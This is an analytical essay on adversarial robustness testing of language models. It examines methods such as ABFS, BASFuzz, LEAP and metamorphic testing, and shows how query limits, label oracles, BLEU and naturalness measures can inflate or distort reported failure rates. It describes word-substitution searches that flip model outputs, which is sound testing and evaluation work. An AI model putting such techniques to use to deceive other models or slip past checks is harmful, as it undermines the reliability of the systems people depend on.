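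Xiao and colleagues warn in the BASFuzz paper that charges for commercial models add up quickly, but the bill for short classification inputs is now fairly modest. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Testing 1,000 inputs with 365 queries each, at 150 tokens in and 20 out per query, would cost about $180 on GPT-6 Sol and about $9 on GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same basic prices as GPT-6 Sol, but its reasoning can't be turned off, and 500 reasoning tokens per query would bring the total to about $2,000.

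Replacing a missing signal is expensive. If the tester had to repeat every query 350 times to estimate a probability, the $180 test would cost more than $60,000.

### Why population-based search dropped out

Particle swarms and genetic algorithms are population-based methods, which develop many texts together. *LEAP* uses a swarm of 60 texts, each starting with one replaced word, and runs for up to 20 rounds. In every round, it moves each text towards that text's best earlier version and the best text in the swarm by copying some of their words. The model's confidence determines which text counts as best. *LEAP* draws some of the step sizes from a Lévy flight, a random pattern of mostly short steps with occasional long jumps, to keep the texts from all staying near their starting points. It may then try replacements word by word in a text and keep the most damaging one.

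On BERT-based software, *LEAP* had a success rate of 81.2% for AG's News, compared with about 70% for the two older population-based methods and less than 10% for the other methods. *LEAP* took 70 seconds per successful case, so a thousand cases would take less than a day. The two older population-based methods took 178 and 205 seconds per successful case.

These results also explain the range of 0% to 24.6% that *LEAP* gives for existing methods on BERT. The range leaves out the older population-based methods, which scored between 58% and 91% on BERT. The comparison didn't include TextFooler or PWWS, so the range doesn't contradict TextFooler's 88.5%.

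Xiao and colleagues report that such methods take 500 minutes or more per successful case on LLMs. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take at least 347 days. Evaluating 60 texts in each of 20 rounds takes 1,200 queries, or 40 minutes at the two seconds per query that ABFS needed on the financial texts. If the program also tries a dozen replacements on every text in every round, the total rises to about 15,000 queries, or 500 minutes.

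For the BASFuzz comparison, Xiao and colleagues set the limit at 180 minutes per successful case, and they give no success rates for the methods they left out. The 500 minutes could be shortened, though, because the 60 texts in a round don't depend on one another. A tester with enough hardware, or a commercial interface that accepts parallel requests, could send them together, but the number of queries would stay the same.

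### Success rates under a query limit

A method's measured success rate depends on how many queries it is allowed. Under a limit of B queries, the success rate is the share of inputs with nᵢ ≤ B, where nᵢ is the number of queries the method needs to reach its first counted failure on input i. Raising B never lowers this rate. At a limit of 100 queries, ABFS would find almost nothing in a 100-word input, because the ranking would use all 100 queries.

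Xiao and colleagues name the query limit as a possible threat to the validity of their ABFS results. They say they adjusted the limit according to the responses of the model under test and used the original papers' settings for the older methods. If the limits differed, a longer search could partly explain a higher success rate on one model, as well as ABFS's six-point lead over PWWS.

A higher query limit also makes it more likely that a random wrong answer will be counted as a successful alteration. If each query has a 0.1% chance of a wrong answer and the alterations have no effect, the success rate would be about 10% at a limit of 100 queries and 86% at 2,000. A tester can measure this effect by running the testing program at the same limit with an alteration step that returns the text unchanged. Any failures it reports then come from the software's own variation, and their rate is the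 baseline for judging the real success rate.

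## How a failure is recognised and how often wrongly

Even after a tester has ruled out random variation, a changed answer is a failure only if the correct answer has stayed the same. In ABFS, Xiao and colleagues define the expected result of a test case as the label of the original input, so the program applies that label to the altered text without checking whether it is still correct.

Write g(I) for the answer that a careful human reader would give to an input I, and y for the label of the seed input. The oracle reports a failure whenever F(I′) ≠ y, but the failure is valid only if

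$$g(I') = y \quad \text{and} \quad F(I') \neq y$$

The oracle never checks the first condition. For a text that was originally positive, this leads to four possible outcomes:

| Correct answer for the altered text | Software's answer | Oracle's verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Pass | Correct answer |
| Positive | Negative | Failure | Valid failure |
| Negative | Negative | Failure | False alarm |
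| Negative | Positive | Pass | Missed failure |

A classifier that ignored the altered word would pass the test in the last row, even though it had missed a change that any reader would notice.

An alteration can change the meaning of a text without changing the correct answer. If "sales rose 5%" becomes "sales rose 6%", the sentiment is still positive. A sentiment test can therefore use alterations that would invalidate a translation test, because a translation has to reproduce the number.

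### The "dampening" example

In the ABFS paper's opening example, changing "boosting" to "dampening" leaves a sentence that begins with good news, because the markets still rise, and ends with bad news. A reader could defend either label. ChatGPT was also less confident in its new answer, which is sensible for a mixed text.

Xiao and colleagues warn that the negative label could lead investors to sell or hedge unnecessarily. But an investor who reads that optimism is fading has some reason to be cautious.

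Their own criticism of the example covers its synonym replacements as well as its deleted characters and inserted symbols. This is odd, because ABFS alters text only by replacing words with synonyms. The change from "boosting" to "dampening" is also a more serious problem than the symbols, because the two words are close to opposites, while a reader can ignore a stray symbol.

A tester could settle such cases by asking several people who haven't seen the original to label the altered text. If nearly all of them say "positive", the failure is valid. If they disagree, the tester should discard the case because the text has no clear correct label.

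Xiao and colleagues report no such check for ABFS. They use the change rate and perplexity, which they consider more reproducible than human evaluation. Both measures can give excellent scores even when the correct answer has changed, since replacing "boosting" with "dampening" alters only one word and reads just as fluently.

### Why false alarms add up

Even a small share of alterations that change the correct answer can produce most of the counted failures. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 random alterations and 50 of them change the correct answer. A good classifier gives the new correct answer in all 50 cases, but the oracle counts these as failures because it expects the original answer. If the classifier also misclassifies 2% of the other 950 texts, that adds 19 valid failures. The oracle then counts 69 failures, of which 72% are false alarms.

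The share of reported failures that are false alarms rises as the software improves. If a better classifier misclassifies only 0.5% of the 950 texts, there are about five valid failures and still 50 false alarms, so the share is 91%.

A search can further increase the share of false alarms, because a word that reverses the meaning should lower the software's confidence in the original label more than a true synonym does. ABFS stops at the first changed label, so if that change is a false alarm, it never searches for a valid failure on the same seed input.

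This could also affect the ranking of methods. ABFS's six-point lead over PWWS would disappear if 90% of PWWS's failures were valid but only 83% of ABFS's were. Xiao and colleagues do not report what share of either method's failures were valid.

Researchers raised this problem before LLMs were common in software. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris and colleagues found that two well-known word-replacement methods often failed to preserve meaning. Tightening the similarity limits to match human judgement sharply reduced the methods' success rate. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual word replacements and concluded that the great majority of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning. Chiang and Lee (2023) reported that the automatic checks in such methods let many invalid replacements through.

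These studies are about BERT-era models, but the quality of a replacement doesn't depend on the model being tested. ABFS and BASFuzz still take their replacements from dictionaries, so the criticism applies to them too. It is probably less serious for classification, because a replacement can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label.

### Correct translations that count as failures

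For translation, the oracle has to compare whole sentences. BASFuzz counts a BLEU score below 0.2 as a failure, a threshold Xiao and colleagues took from earlier work on machine translation testing.

Suppose the reference translation is "The tenant may terminate the contract" and the software outputs "The lessee may end the contract", which is also correct. The output shares four of its six words with the reference and one of its five two-word sequences, "the contract", but no three-word or four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies the four shares together, so the score is 0 and the oracle records a failure.

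Some programs avoid such zeros by smoothing, which adds a small amount to each count. If the program adds one to both the matches and the totals for sequences longer than one word, the same translation scores 0.32 and passes. The formula in the BASFuzz paper has no smoothing, though the published code may differ.

BLEU can also miss serious errors. In the next example, the reference is "The tenant may terminate the contract under these conditions".

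| Output | Correct? | Shared sequences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lessee may end the contract in these circumstances | Yes | 5/9, 1/8, 0/7, 0/6 | 0 |
| The tenant must terminate the contract under these conditions | No | 8/9, 6/8, 4/7, 3/6 | 0.66 |

The second output turns a permission into an obligation. Xiao and colleagues use this same error to show why translation software needs testing, yet in this sentence it would pass their oracle by a wide margin.

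The reference can also stop fitting the altered text, as in the earlier change from "vehicle" to "car". If the software translates a ten-word sentence exactly as in the reference, the translation scores 1. If BASFuzz then changes one word in the middle and the software translates the new sentence correctly, the score drops to 0.66. If BASFuzz instead changes two words, which end up fourth and seventh in the translation, no four-word sequence matches the reference and the unsmoothed score is 0. The oracle then reports a failure even though the translation is correct.

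Many correct translations also start with a score well below 1, because a sentence can be translated well in many ways. An even smaller drop then takes them below 0.2. The 89.1% success rate on Llama-3-70B may therefore include many correct translations. Someone who knows both languages could estimate how many by reading a sample of the altered texts alongside the software's translations, without looking at the reference.

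### Test cases that also break a second model

Running a test case on a second model may not be a good way to confirm that a failure is valid. On AG's News, 82.4% of the test cases that ABFS generated while testing Llama-2-13B also caused Llama-2-70B to fail. When ABFS searched for failures on Llama-2-70B itself, its success rate was only 55.2%. This is surprising, because a search that uses the larger model's answers should find failures on that model more often than a search without them.

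Part of the explanation may be that the transferred test cases come from a selected set of inputs. ABFS had already succeeded on these texts with the smaller model, so they may be easier to break in general. If the transferred cases broke only inputs that ABFS could also break directly, the transfer rate could be no higher than

$$\frac{\text{direct success rate on the 70B model}}{\text{direct success rate on the 13B model}}$$

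This assumes that both models started with the same correctly answered inputs. The table compares this limit with the results Xiao and colleagues report, both in percent.

| Data set | Direct, 13B | Direct, 70B | Limit for transfer | Actual transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank | 95.7 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 66.8 |
| AG's News | 70.8 | 55.2 | 78.0 | 82.4 |
| MR | 98.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 | 61.0 |

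Selection could explain most of the result on AG's News, but not the result on film reviews, where ABFS broke 98.1% of the inputs on the smaller model and so excluded very few. The transferred cases alone broke about 60% of all the film review inputs on the larger model, ten percentage points more than the direct search did.

Transfer to other models is poor evidence that a failure is valid, because alterations that change the meaning of the text would also transfer at high rates. If an alteration turns good news into bad news, any competent model should change its answer, so a false alarm will often transfer better than a valid failure.

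However, changed meaning doesn't explain why transfer beat the direct search. ABFS could have made the same alterations when it tested the larger model, and the false alarms would have counted as successes there too. The direct search may have missed them, perhaps because the larger model's stated confidence was a poor guide, which would be evidence of a weak test. The larger model may also have already misclassified some of the original texts, which a direct test would leave out.

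The two models may also share real weaknesses, since both belong to the Llama 2 family. Xiao and colleagues interpret the transfer results this way and credit ABFS with finding more general flaws than the older methods do. But on the financial texts, ABFS's cases transferred to the larger model less often than those of PWWS, TextBugger and TextFooler, which all had transfer rates of 72% to 75%.

Testing an unrelated model would help tell these explanations apart. A weakness specific to Llama 2 should transfer less often to Mistral or Yi, whereas a false alarm should transfer about as well as before. The tester should also run the original texts on the second model and exclude any it gets wrong.

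### Comparing two outputs without a label

A metamorphic relation lets the tester do without the label. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big)$$

R_i is a relation between the inputs, and R_o is the relation that should hold between the outputs when R_i holds. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two answers should be the same. The oracle reports a failure when R_i holds but R_o doesn't.

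Most of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected from 44 papers expect equivalent outputs, but some expect the output to change. For example, replacing a word with its opposite should usually change the label, and adding a positive sentence to a review should make its sentiment more positive. Such a relation could catch the classifier that ignores "dampening", which would pass an ordinary robustness test.

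Some relations for translation require that when the tester replaces one word, such as "vehicle" with "car", only the translation of that word changes. This avoids the outdated reference in BASFuzz, but a correct translation may need other changes too, such as a different article or verb ending.

*LLMORPH* gives an example of a failure found without a label. GPT-4o received the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and had to name the geological features that glaciers form, using only this information. It answered "unknown". When the program added extra spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

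The inconsistency is real, since spaces shouldn't matter, but it is less clear which answer was wrong. Glaciers do carve cirques, so "unknown" is right only because the sentence doesn't mention this and the prompt told the model to use nothing else. A footnote wrongly justifies "unknown" by saying that cirques form glaciers and not the other way round.

### How many faults the relations found

Cho and colleagues tested 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. All three are now well out of date. The models answered questions about a text, judged whether one sentence follows from another (inference), scored the sentiment of film reviews and identified how two people or things are related. Unlike ABFS, the program altered only the text, not the prompt.

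The program made about 561,000 comparisons, each between the answer to an original input and the answer to one or more altered versions. On average, 18% of them violated the relation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%.

The failure rate depended more on the relation tested than on the model. Swapping two people or things in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, should reverse the answer, but the models failed this test 80% of the time. Two relations based on chains of logical inference produced almost no failures.

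The data sets also had labels, so Cho and colleagues could check whether the answer to the original input was right. The last column of the table gives an estimate, based on their rounded results, of how many of the wrong answers the relations exposed.

| Task | Comparisons that violated the relation | Original answers wrong according to the label | Share of these that the relations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
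| Question answering | 12% | 24% | about 13% |
| Inference | 17% | 29% | about 21% |
| Sentiment | 25% | 18% | about 28% |
| Relation extraction | 32% | 87% | about 34% |

The metamorphic relations missed most of the wrong answers in every task. A model that answers a question wrongly will often give the same wrong answer to a paraphrase, and two matching answers satisfy the relation even if both are wrong. Metamorphic testing measures consistency, so it can't replace a test of accuracy.

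The 87% for relation extraction is due more to the labels than to the models. Someone can be both the son and the successor of a king, but the label gives only one of these relations.

In about 11% of all comparisons, the relation failed although the original answer was correct. Cho and colleagues count these as faults that labelled testing misses. A test that checks only the original inputs would miss them, but a robustness test such as ABFS would catch them too, because it compares the answer for the altered text with the original label. Some of the 11% are false alarms.

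### How often the verdict was wrong

To find out how many violations were real, Cho and colleagues drew three at random for each combination of model, task and relation and read them by hand. They judged 62% of the 967 violations to be real faults, so 38% were false alarms. (Their introduction gives the number as 937, but three violations from each of the 324 combinations would make 972, so 967 is more plausible.)

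The three researchers divided the violations among themselves and do not report how often they would have agreed. The sample also gives every combination the same weight, regardless of how many violations it produced, so the 62% is an average over kinds of test. The share among all violations could be higher or lower. If it were also 62%, about 11% of the comparisons would have exposed a real fault, instead of 18%.

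The average combines very different results. *LLMORPH*, which summarises the same experiment, gives false-alarm rates between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The share of real faults was similar for all three models, so the better models did not produce a noticeably larger share of false alarms, although the calculation with 1,000 alterations suggests they would. The three models may have been too close in ability to show the effect.

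Cho and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate of 38%, which is higher than the highest rate in 11 of the 15 earlier papers on language software they list, although they consider the rates comparable. Only some of the translation studies and one on question answering reported rates that high. The new experiment covered more relations and applied some of them to tasks they were not designed for, which may explain part of the difference.

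Faulty alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which even a human reader might not understand. In other cases the alteration was too small, and the relation required a different answer when nothing important had changed. Hermes 2, one of the LLMs under test, wrote the more complex alterations, but this didn't prevent such errors.

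Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. For free text, the program converts both answers into vectors and measures their similarity. A score of at least 0.8 counts as equivalent and a score of 0.4 or less as different. Answers that score in between count as neither, so they violate the relation whether it requires equivalent or different answers. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the program failed to match "unknown" with a longer reply that meant the same thing.

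The relation may also be too strict for the task. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* introduces the idea with a sentiment test in which "The movie is good" becomes "The movie is excellent" and the label should stay the same. This works if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. If the software returns a score, however, the second sentence should get a higher one. LLMORPH allows scores to differ by only 0.1, so it could report a failure when the software correctly scores the stronger wording higher.

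Repeating a test doesn't remove the false alarms that come from faulty alterations. Cho and colleagues reran all the violations nine times. Among those they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty alteration failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. A tester who kept only the most repeatable failures would therefore keep a larger share of these false alarms than of the real faults. Repetition worked better against false alarms caused by errors in comparing the outputs, few of which recurred every time.

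Developers can reduce false alarms by choosing relations that have worked well before. Cho and colleagues recommend three with high failure rates and few false alarms: inserting words, swapping the two sides of a one-way relation, and writing nouns and adjectives in capitals. The last is debatable because it requires the sentiment score to become stronger, and a developer may reasonably want "GREAT film" and "great film" to get the same score.

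It also helps to test software whose outputs a program can compare exactly. The survey describes MRSQLGen, which tests software that turns questions into database queries. MRSQLGen rewords a question, runs the queries generated from both versions and compares the results. Differently worded queries can return the same rows, so comparing results avoids false alarms caused by the queries' wording. The tester still has to check that the reworded question asks for the same thing.

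## How naturalness is measured and where the measures fail

A failure can be valid even though no user would write the text that caused it, so testers need a separate measure of how natural their test cases are. Naturalness is hard to measure partly because "natural" can mean that a text is fluent, that it is grammatical, that a real user might send it to this software, or that a reader wouldn't notice the alteration. A text often has some of these properties but not others. The table shows three altered versions of the earlier headline, followed by a reworded version of the fixed prompt in the investment firm's classifier.

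| Text | Fluent | Grammatical | Plausible from a user | Hard to notice as altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's share damage rose as its losses declined | No | Yes | No | No |
| companys share price rose as it's losses declined | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| With losses shrinking, the company's stock gained ground | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the reader has the original |
| Please judge the mood of the following news report | Yes | Yes | No, because the firm writes the prompt | Yes |

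Not all researchers mean the same thing by naturalness. In the ABFS paper, Xiao and colleagues want test cases that resemble real users' messages, but they measure how few words changed and how fluent the text is. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2023) defines naturalness as the impression that a human produced the text. A message full of typing errors could give that impression but score badly on fluency.

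### Change rate

The change rate is an average over a method's successful test cases:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{1}{N_{suc}} \sum_{k=1}^{N_{suc}} \frac{d_k}{n_k} \times 100\%$$

N_suc is the number of successful test cases, as in the success rate. For test case k, d_k is the number of replaced words and n_k is the number of words in the whole input. Because n_k includes the prompt, ABFS's 0.91% on Financial Phrasebank is still about one word per input.

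(The 0.91% is also the best result from any of the five models. Xiao and colleagues quote it alongside a perplexity of 46.5, which comes from a different model. The averages for the financial texts are 0.97% and 48.2.)

Prompt length may also explain why Xiao and colleagues report an average change rate for BASFuzz of 3.7% in translation but 1.1% in classification. Their example of a translation prompt has only eight words. If a 20-word sentence were attached, changing one of the 28 words would give a rate of 3.6%. BASFuzz may therefore have changed about one word per input in both tasks.

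The change rate also ignores the kind of change, so a deleted letter and a well-chosen synonym each count as one changed word. In the ABFS ablation on Llama-2-13B, random character edits had change rates of 1.0% to 1.2%, nearly the same as WordNet synonyms at 0.9% to 1.0%. A fluent rewrite such as "With losses shrinking, the company's stock gained ground" would have a very high change rate, because few of the original words remain. The measure estimates how easily someone could spot the alteration by comparing the text with the original, but a user's message has no original to compare it with.

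Xiao and colleagues treat a low change rate as evidence that alterations are hard to notice when BASFuzz has the lowest rate, but not when another method does. On Czech texts with Mistral-7B, ABFS altered 3.0% of the words and BASFuzz 4.5%. Xiao and colleagues attribute such results to small models' tendency to hallucinate, and argue that the lower rate doesn't show better concealment. But the change rate is the share of input words altered, so a hallucination in the output could lower it only by ending the search sooner.

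Averaging over successful cases alone can also penalise a thorough method. Suppose method A breaks 500 inputs by changing one word in each. Method B breaks the same 500 with the same changes, and breaks another 300 by changing three words in each. B changes 1.75 words per case on average, so it looks less natural than A even though it did equally well on the shared inputs. When Yoo and colleagues compared search methods, they avoided this problem by counting altered words only in texts that every method had broken.

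### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model can predict a text from left to right:

$$\text{PPL}(I) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here w_i is the i-th of n tokens, and p is the probability the language model assigned to it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice between 50 equally likely tokens. Odd wording usually raises the perplexity because the model assigns it a low probability.

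Like the change rate, perplexity is an average, so one bad word may barely raise it in a long input. Suppose a text has a perplexity of 48 and a replacement makes one token 100 times less probable, without affecting the others. The perplexity rises to only 50 if the text has 110 tokens, but to 59 if it has 22.

The two measures can also rank methods in opposite ways. The table averages the results in the ABFS paper over all 15 settings.

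| Method | Change rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| StressTest | 8.2% | 56.7 |
| CheckList | 2.5% | 63.1 |
| TextBugger | 4.3% | 63.0 |
| TextFooler | 2.4% | 59.1 |
| PWWS | 2.9% | 57.7 |
| ABFS | 1.0% | 49.5 |

ABFS has the best change rate and the best perplexity. Among the older methods, StressTest has the best perplexity but by far the worst change rate. Language models easily predict common words and repeated phrases, so StressTest's "and true is true" may lower its average perplexity. StressTest also succeeded on far fewer inputs than most of the other methods, and those inputs may have been easier to predict from the start.

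The ABFS ablation gives another odd result. These are the perplexities for Llama-2-13B with different kinds of alteration:

| Alteration | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word edits | 46.5 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| WordNet synonyms | 49.5 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| GloVe neighbours | 51.7 | 44.0 | 58.9 |
| Random character edits | 54.8 | 47.0 | 59.6 |

Randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words produced lower perplexity than substituting WordNet synonyms on two of the three data sets. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless say that WordNet gives more natural test cases than the alternatives. The random edits may have scored low partly because common wording has low perplexity. If an edit deletes a little-known company's name, it removes the word that was hardest to predict, so perplexity can fall even though the sentence no longer has a subject.

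The averages probably also cover very different numbers of texts. Random word edits succeeded on at most about 15 film reviews per run, while synonym substitutions succeeded on nearly all the reviews. Xiao and colleagues don't specify which cases they used to average perplexity. If they used only successful cases, as they did for the change rate, the 47.3 is an average over a few reviews that were unusually easy to break.

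They also don't name the language model that calculated the perplexities or give values for the unaltered inputs. Without those values, nobody can tell how much of ABFS's 49.5 comes from the alterations and how much from the news style and the prompt. The difference in perplexity between an altered text and its seed input would be more informative.

Perplexities from different languages are even harder to compare. BASFuzz's average perplexity was 166 on Czech texts, 116 on German and 64 on Russian. The low Russian average is more likely due to the language model splitting Cyrillic words into many small tokens than to the test cases being so much more natural. The later tokens in a word are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which lowers the average per token.

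### Grammar errors

A grammar checker's error count doesn't depend on how common the words are. In the BASFuzz experiments, Xiao and colleagues ran LanguageTool, an open-source grammar and spelling checker, on the successful translation test cases. BASFuzz's test cases had the fewest errors, averaging 12.5 each, compared with 15.9 for VFA's.

Even 12.5 errors is strangely high for inputs of perhaps 30 words in which BASFuzz replaced about one, because one bad synonym can cause an error or two, but not twelve. Each input combines an English prompt with a Czech, German or Russian sentence, and Xiao and colleagues don't say which language they set in LanguageTool. It could have marked most words in a German sentence as misspelt if it was set to English, or the English prompt if it was set to German.

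The BASFuzz paper also gives no error counts for the seed inputs, but its ablation on Phi-4 allows a rough estimate. Of the four versions of the search, those that altered a larger share of the words had more errors in their output. Fitting a straight line through the four results for each language and extending it to zero altered words gives about 10 errors for Czech, 8 for German and 12 for Russian. These estimates are crude, with only four points per language, but they suggest that most of the errors were there before BASFuzz changed anything.

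A better measure would be the number of errors in the altered text minus the number in its seed input. But a grammar checker would still accept "The company's share damage rose as its losses declined", because it is grammatical. It would flag "companys share price rose as it's losses declined", which a busy analyst might well type. Error counts are therefore a poor measure of whether a real user could have written the text.

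Xiao and colleagues treat errors inconsistently. They count fewer errors as better quality, but they also write that moderate errors don't reduce a test's effectiveness and can help show how the software handles non-standard inputs. Under the second view, a realistic test should contain about as many errors as real users make, and removing them all would make it less natural.

### AEON

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of tests for image recognition, where simple rules and distance measures often fail to capture what people perceive. For text, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) tried to build a better automatic measure in *AEON* and checked it against human ratings. AEON takes an original text and its altered version and gives separate scores for meaning and naturalness.

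The meaning score is designed to stop one altered word from disappearing in the average. AEON works in four steps:

1. It finds the positions where the two texts differ.
2. Around each position it takes a patch of five tokens, with two on either side of the change.
3. It compares the patches, and also the whole texts, by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The vectors come from a language model and depend on the surrounding words.
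4. It combines the lowest patch similarity, the average patch similarity and the whole-text similarity:

$$\text{Sim} = 0.1\, s_{min} + 0.2\, s_{avg} + 0.7\, s_{text}$$

Whole-text similarity has a weight of 70%, but patch similarity can still affect the score more. If one altered word lowers the patch similarity from 1 to 0.5 and the whole-text similarity from 1 to 0.98, the patch lowers the score by 0.15 and the whole text lowers it by only 0.014. Huang and colleagues illustrate the need for context with a question about an iPhone "plugged into the charger after 100% indicted", in which "indicted" replaces "charged" even though the two words are synonyms only in the legal sense.

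For naturalness, AEON hides each token in turn and has BERT estimate the probability of the hidden token from the words on both sides. Write p_i for that probability. The score is

$$\text{Nat} = 0.6 \min_i p_i + 0.4 \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The large weight on the least probable token mostly solves the problem of long inputs. If every token but one has a probability of 0.5, and a replacement lowers the remaining token's probability from 0.3 to 0.01, the score falls from 0.37 to 0.18 in a nine-token headline and from 0.38 to 0.20 in a 110-token input.

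Huang and colleagues want the score to reflect how likely a real user is to write the text, but it measures how predictable the least predictable word is, so natural text can score badly. BERT would give a little-known company's name a probability near zero, so an unaltered headline about that company could score as badly as one with an absurd synonym. A real user's typing errors would also lower the score.

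### How well AEON agrees with people

To get human ratings, Huang and colleagues applied four word-level testing methods to BERT-based software on five data sets of reviews, sentence pairs and questions. This produced 8,000 test cases, 3,262 of which counted as failures. They drew 100 failures per data set and had three people judge each one. The raters, who all had English as their first language and at least a bachelor's degree, scored from 1 to 5 how natural the altered text was and how closely its meaning matched the original. They also did the classification task themselves.

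By these ratings, 57% of the failures were unnatural and 71% no longer had the original meaning. Only 15% had neither problem, which means that 43% had both. In 44% of cases the raters' answer differed from the expected one, making the failure a false alarm. (Huang and colleagues conclude that only 1,435 of the 8,000 test cases exposed real errors, but 1,435 is 44% of the 3,262 failures and so the estimated number of false alarms. The estimate for real errors should be about 1,827.)

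The 57% figure doesn't directly apply to ABFS or BASFuzz, which choose replacements differently. But human judgement supports the complaint about unnatural test cases, at least for the methods in the study.

AEON's naturalness score agreed only moderately with the raters. Averaged over the data sets, it ranked a text that people rated natural above one they rated unnatural about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average precision, which summarises how well the score picks out unnatural texts at different cut-offs, was 0.69. A random score would have reached about 0.57, the share of unnatural texts in the sample.

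Huang and colleagues also report a result that looks much stronger, an average correlation of 0.82 between AEON's naturalness score and the human ratings. On MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, the correlation is 0.98, but AEON ranks only 65% of the pairs of texts correctly. If 0.98 were the correlation between individual scores, AEON would rank nearly every pair of texts correctly, so Huang and colleagues probably averaged the scores within groups of texts before calculating it. The 65% is the relevant figure for a tester deciding whether to keep a particular test case.

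The naturalness comparison was also easy for AEON to win because it included only measures of how a text activates the parts of a neural network, which nobody designed to judge language. It left out ordinary perplexity, so the results don't show whether AEON improves on it. AEON did better on the meaning score, ranking about 74% of pairs correctly.

Filtering with both scores still raised the average naturalness rating from 2.9 to 3.3 out of 5 and cut the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%. A tester who used AEON this way would still have to read some bad test cases, but fewer than without it.

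### What readers notice

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people on how they perceived more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine word-replacement methods. An earlier survey they discuss had ten participants and covered only two methods.

Their participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as changed by a computer and identified the exact altered word in 52.4% of cases. The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people suspect unaltered texts. The second is harder to explain by general suspicion, because a random guess in a 20-word text with one altered word would be right 5% of the time.

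Many of these alterations were therefore obvious to readers who had been asked to look for them. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing methods wouldn't work against software in real settings where people also read the text. This matters most for an attacker who must get past a human reader. A software tester can use an alteration that people notice, provided that a real user might have written the text. Real users write clumsy messages, for example, so a tester can use one even if the altered word is easy to spot.

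### LLMs as judges

An LLM could rate test cases more cheaply than people can, and a tester could ask it whether a customer might write a given text. Recent studies of LLM judges cover related questions, but they don't establish how well an LLM would judge whether an altered input is natural.

The closest concerns meaning. For *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and an LLM judged 150 examples, including whether each altered input still meant the same as the original. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

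$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

p_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two judges agree on 82% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.64. The LLM reached 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, while the two people reached 0.63 with each other. It was thus about as good a judge of meaning as another person, although people themselves often disagreed.

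*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) is closer in subject because its judge scored both grammar and meaning, but the texts it scored were generated by models. Qwen3.5-35B agreed with human verdicts on 80.9% of 100 texts, while its accuracy against GPT-5.4's verdicts was only 73.4%. A test that uses an LLM to judge naturalness could therefore give quite different results with another LLM.

Studies disagree about how well LLMs judge grammar. According to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a 2023 study found that LLMs judged grammar inaccurately and said "yes" too often. A 2024 study gave LLMs the same items with prompts closer to the instructions people had received, and the LLMs matched the intended answers better than people did. It attributed some of the human "errors" to real differences in what speakers find acceptable. So the wording of the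 judge's prompt matters, and there may be no single correct answer to compare the judge with.

The same paper tests what happens when an LLM replaces people in checking a grammar benchmark. As its title states, the benchmark becomes easier for language models. Similarly, an LLM judge in robustness testing may reject wording that is unfamiliar to LLMs but ordinary to people, such as a regional expression or an old-fashioned phrase. If the software under test has trouble with the same wording, the judge would discard real failures and make the software look more robust than it is.

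A tester can check an LLM judge against human raters before relying on it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a procedure that leaves out one rater at a time and compares both that person and the LLM with the remaining raters. The LLM is an acceptable substitute if, for at least half of the raters, it agrees with the others at least as well as the left-out rater does. For naturalness, the raters should know the software's users, since native speakers may not know how drivers talk to a car or how analysts abbreviate.

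### Searching against a weak measure

A naturalness measure that works well on ordinary texts can still fail on the output of a search. Suppose a testing program has 1,000 candidate texts, of which 200 are natural and 800 are not. A naturalness check accepts all the natural texts and wrongly accepts 5% of the others, so it classifies 96% of the candidates correctly. Suppose also that the software fails on 1% of the natural texts and 20% of the unnatural ones, because odd wording causes more errors. Testing the accepted texts would then produce about 10 failures, 8 of them on unnatural texts.

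| | Natural | Unnatural | Share unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| Accepted by the check | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| Accepted, and the software fails | 2 | 8 | 80% |

The check lowered the share of unnatural texts from 80% to 17%, but the search brought it back to 80% by selecting the texts that break the software. The remaining unnatural texts are ones the check missed. A larger search is more likely to find such texts, so a check's accuracy on randomly chosen texts is a poor guide to how it will perform during a search.

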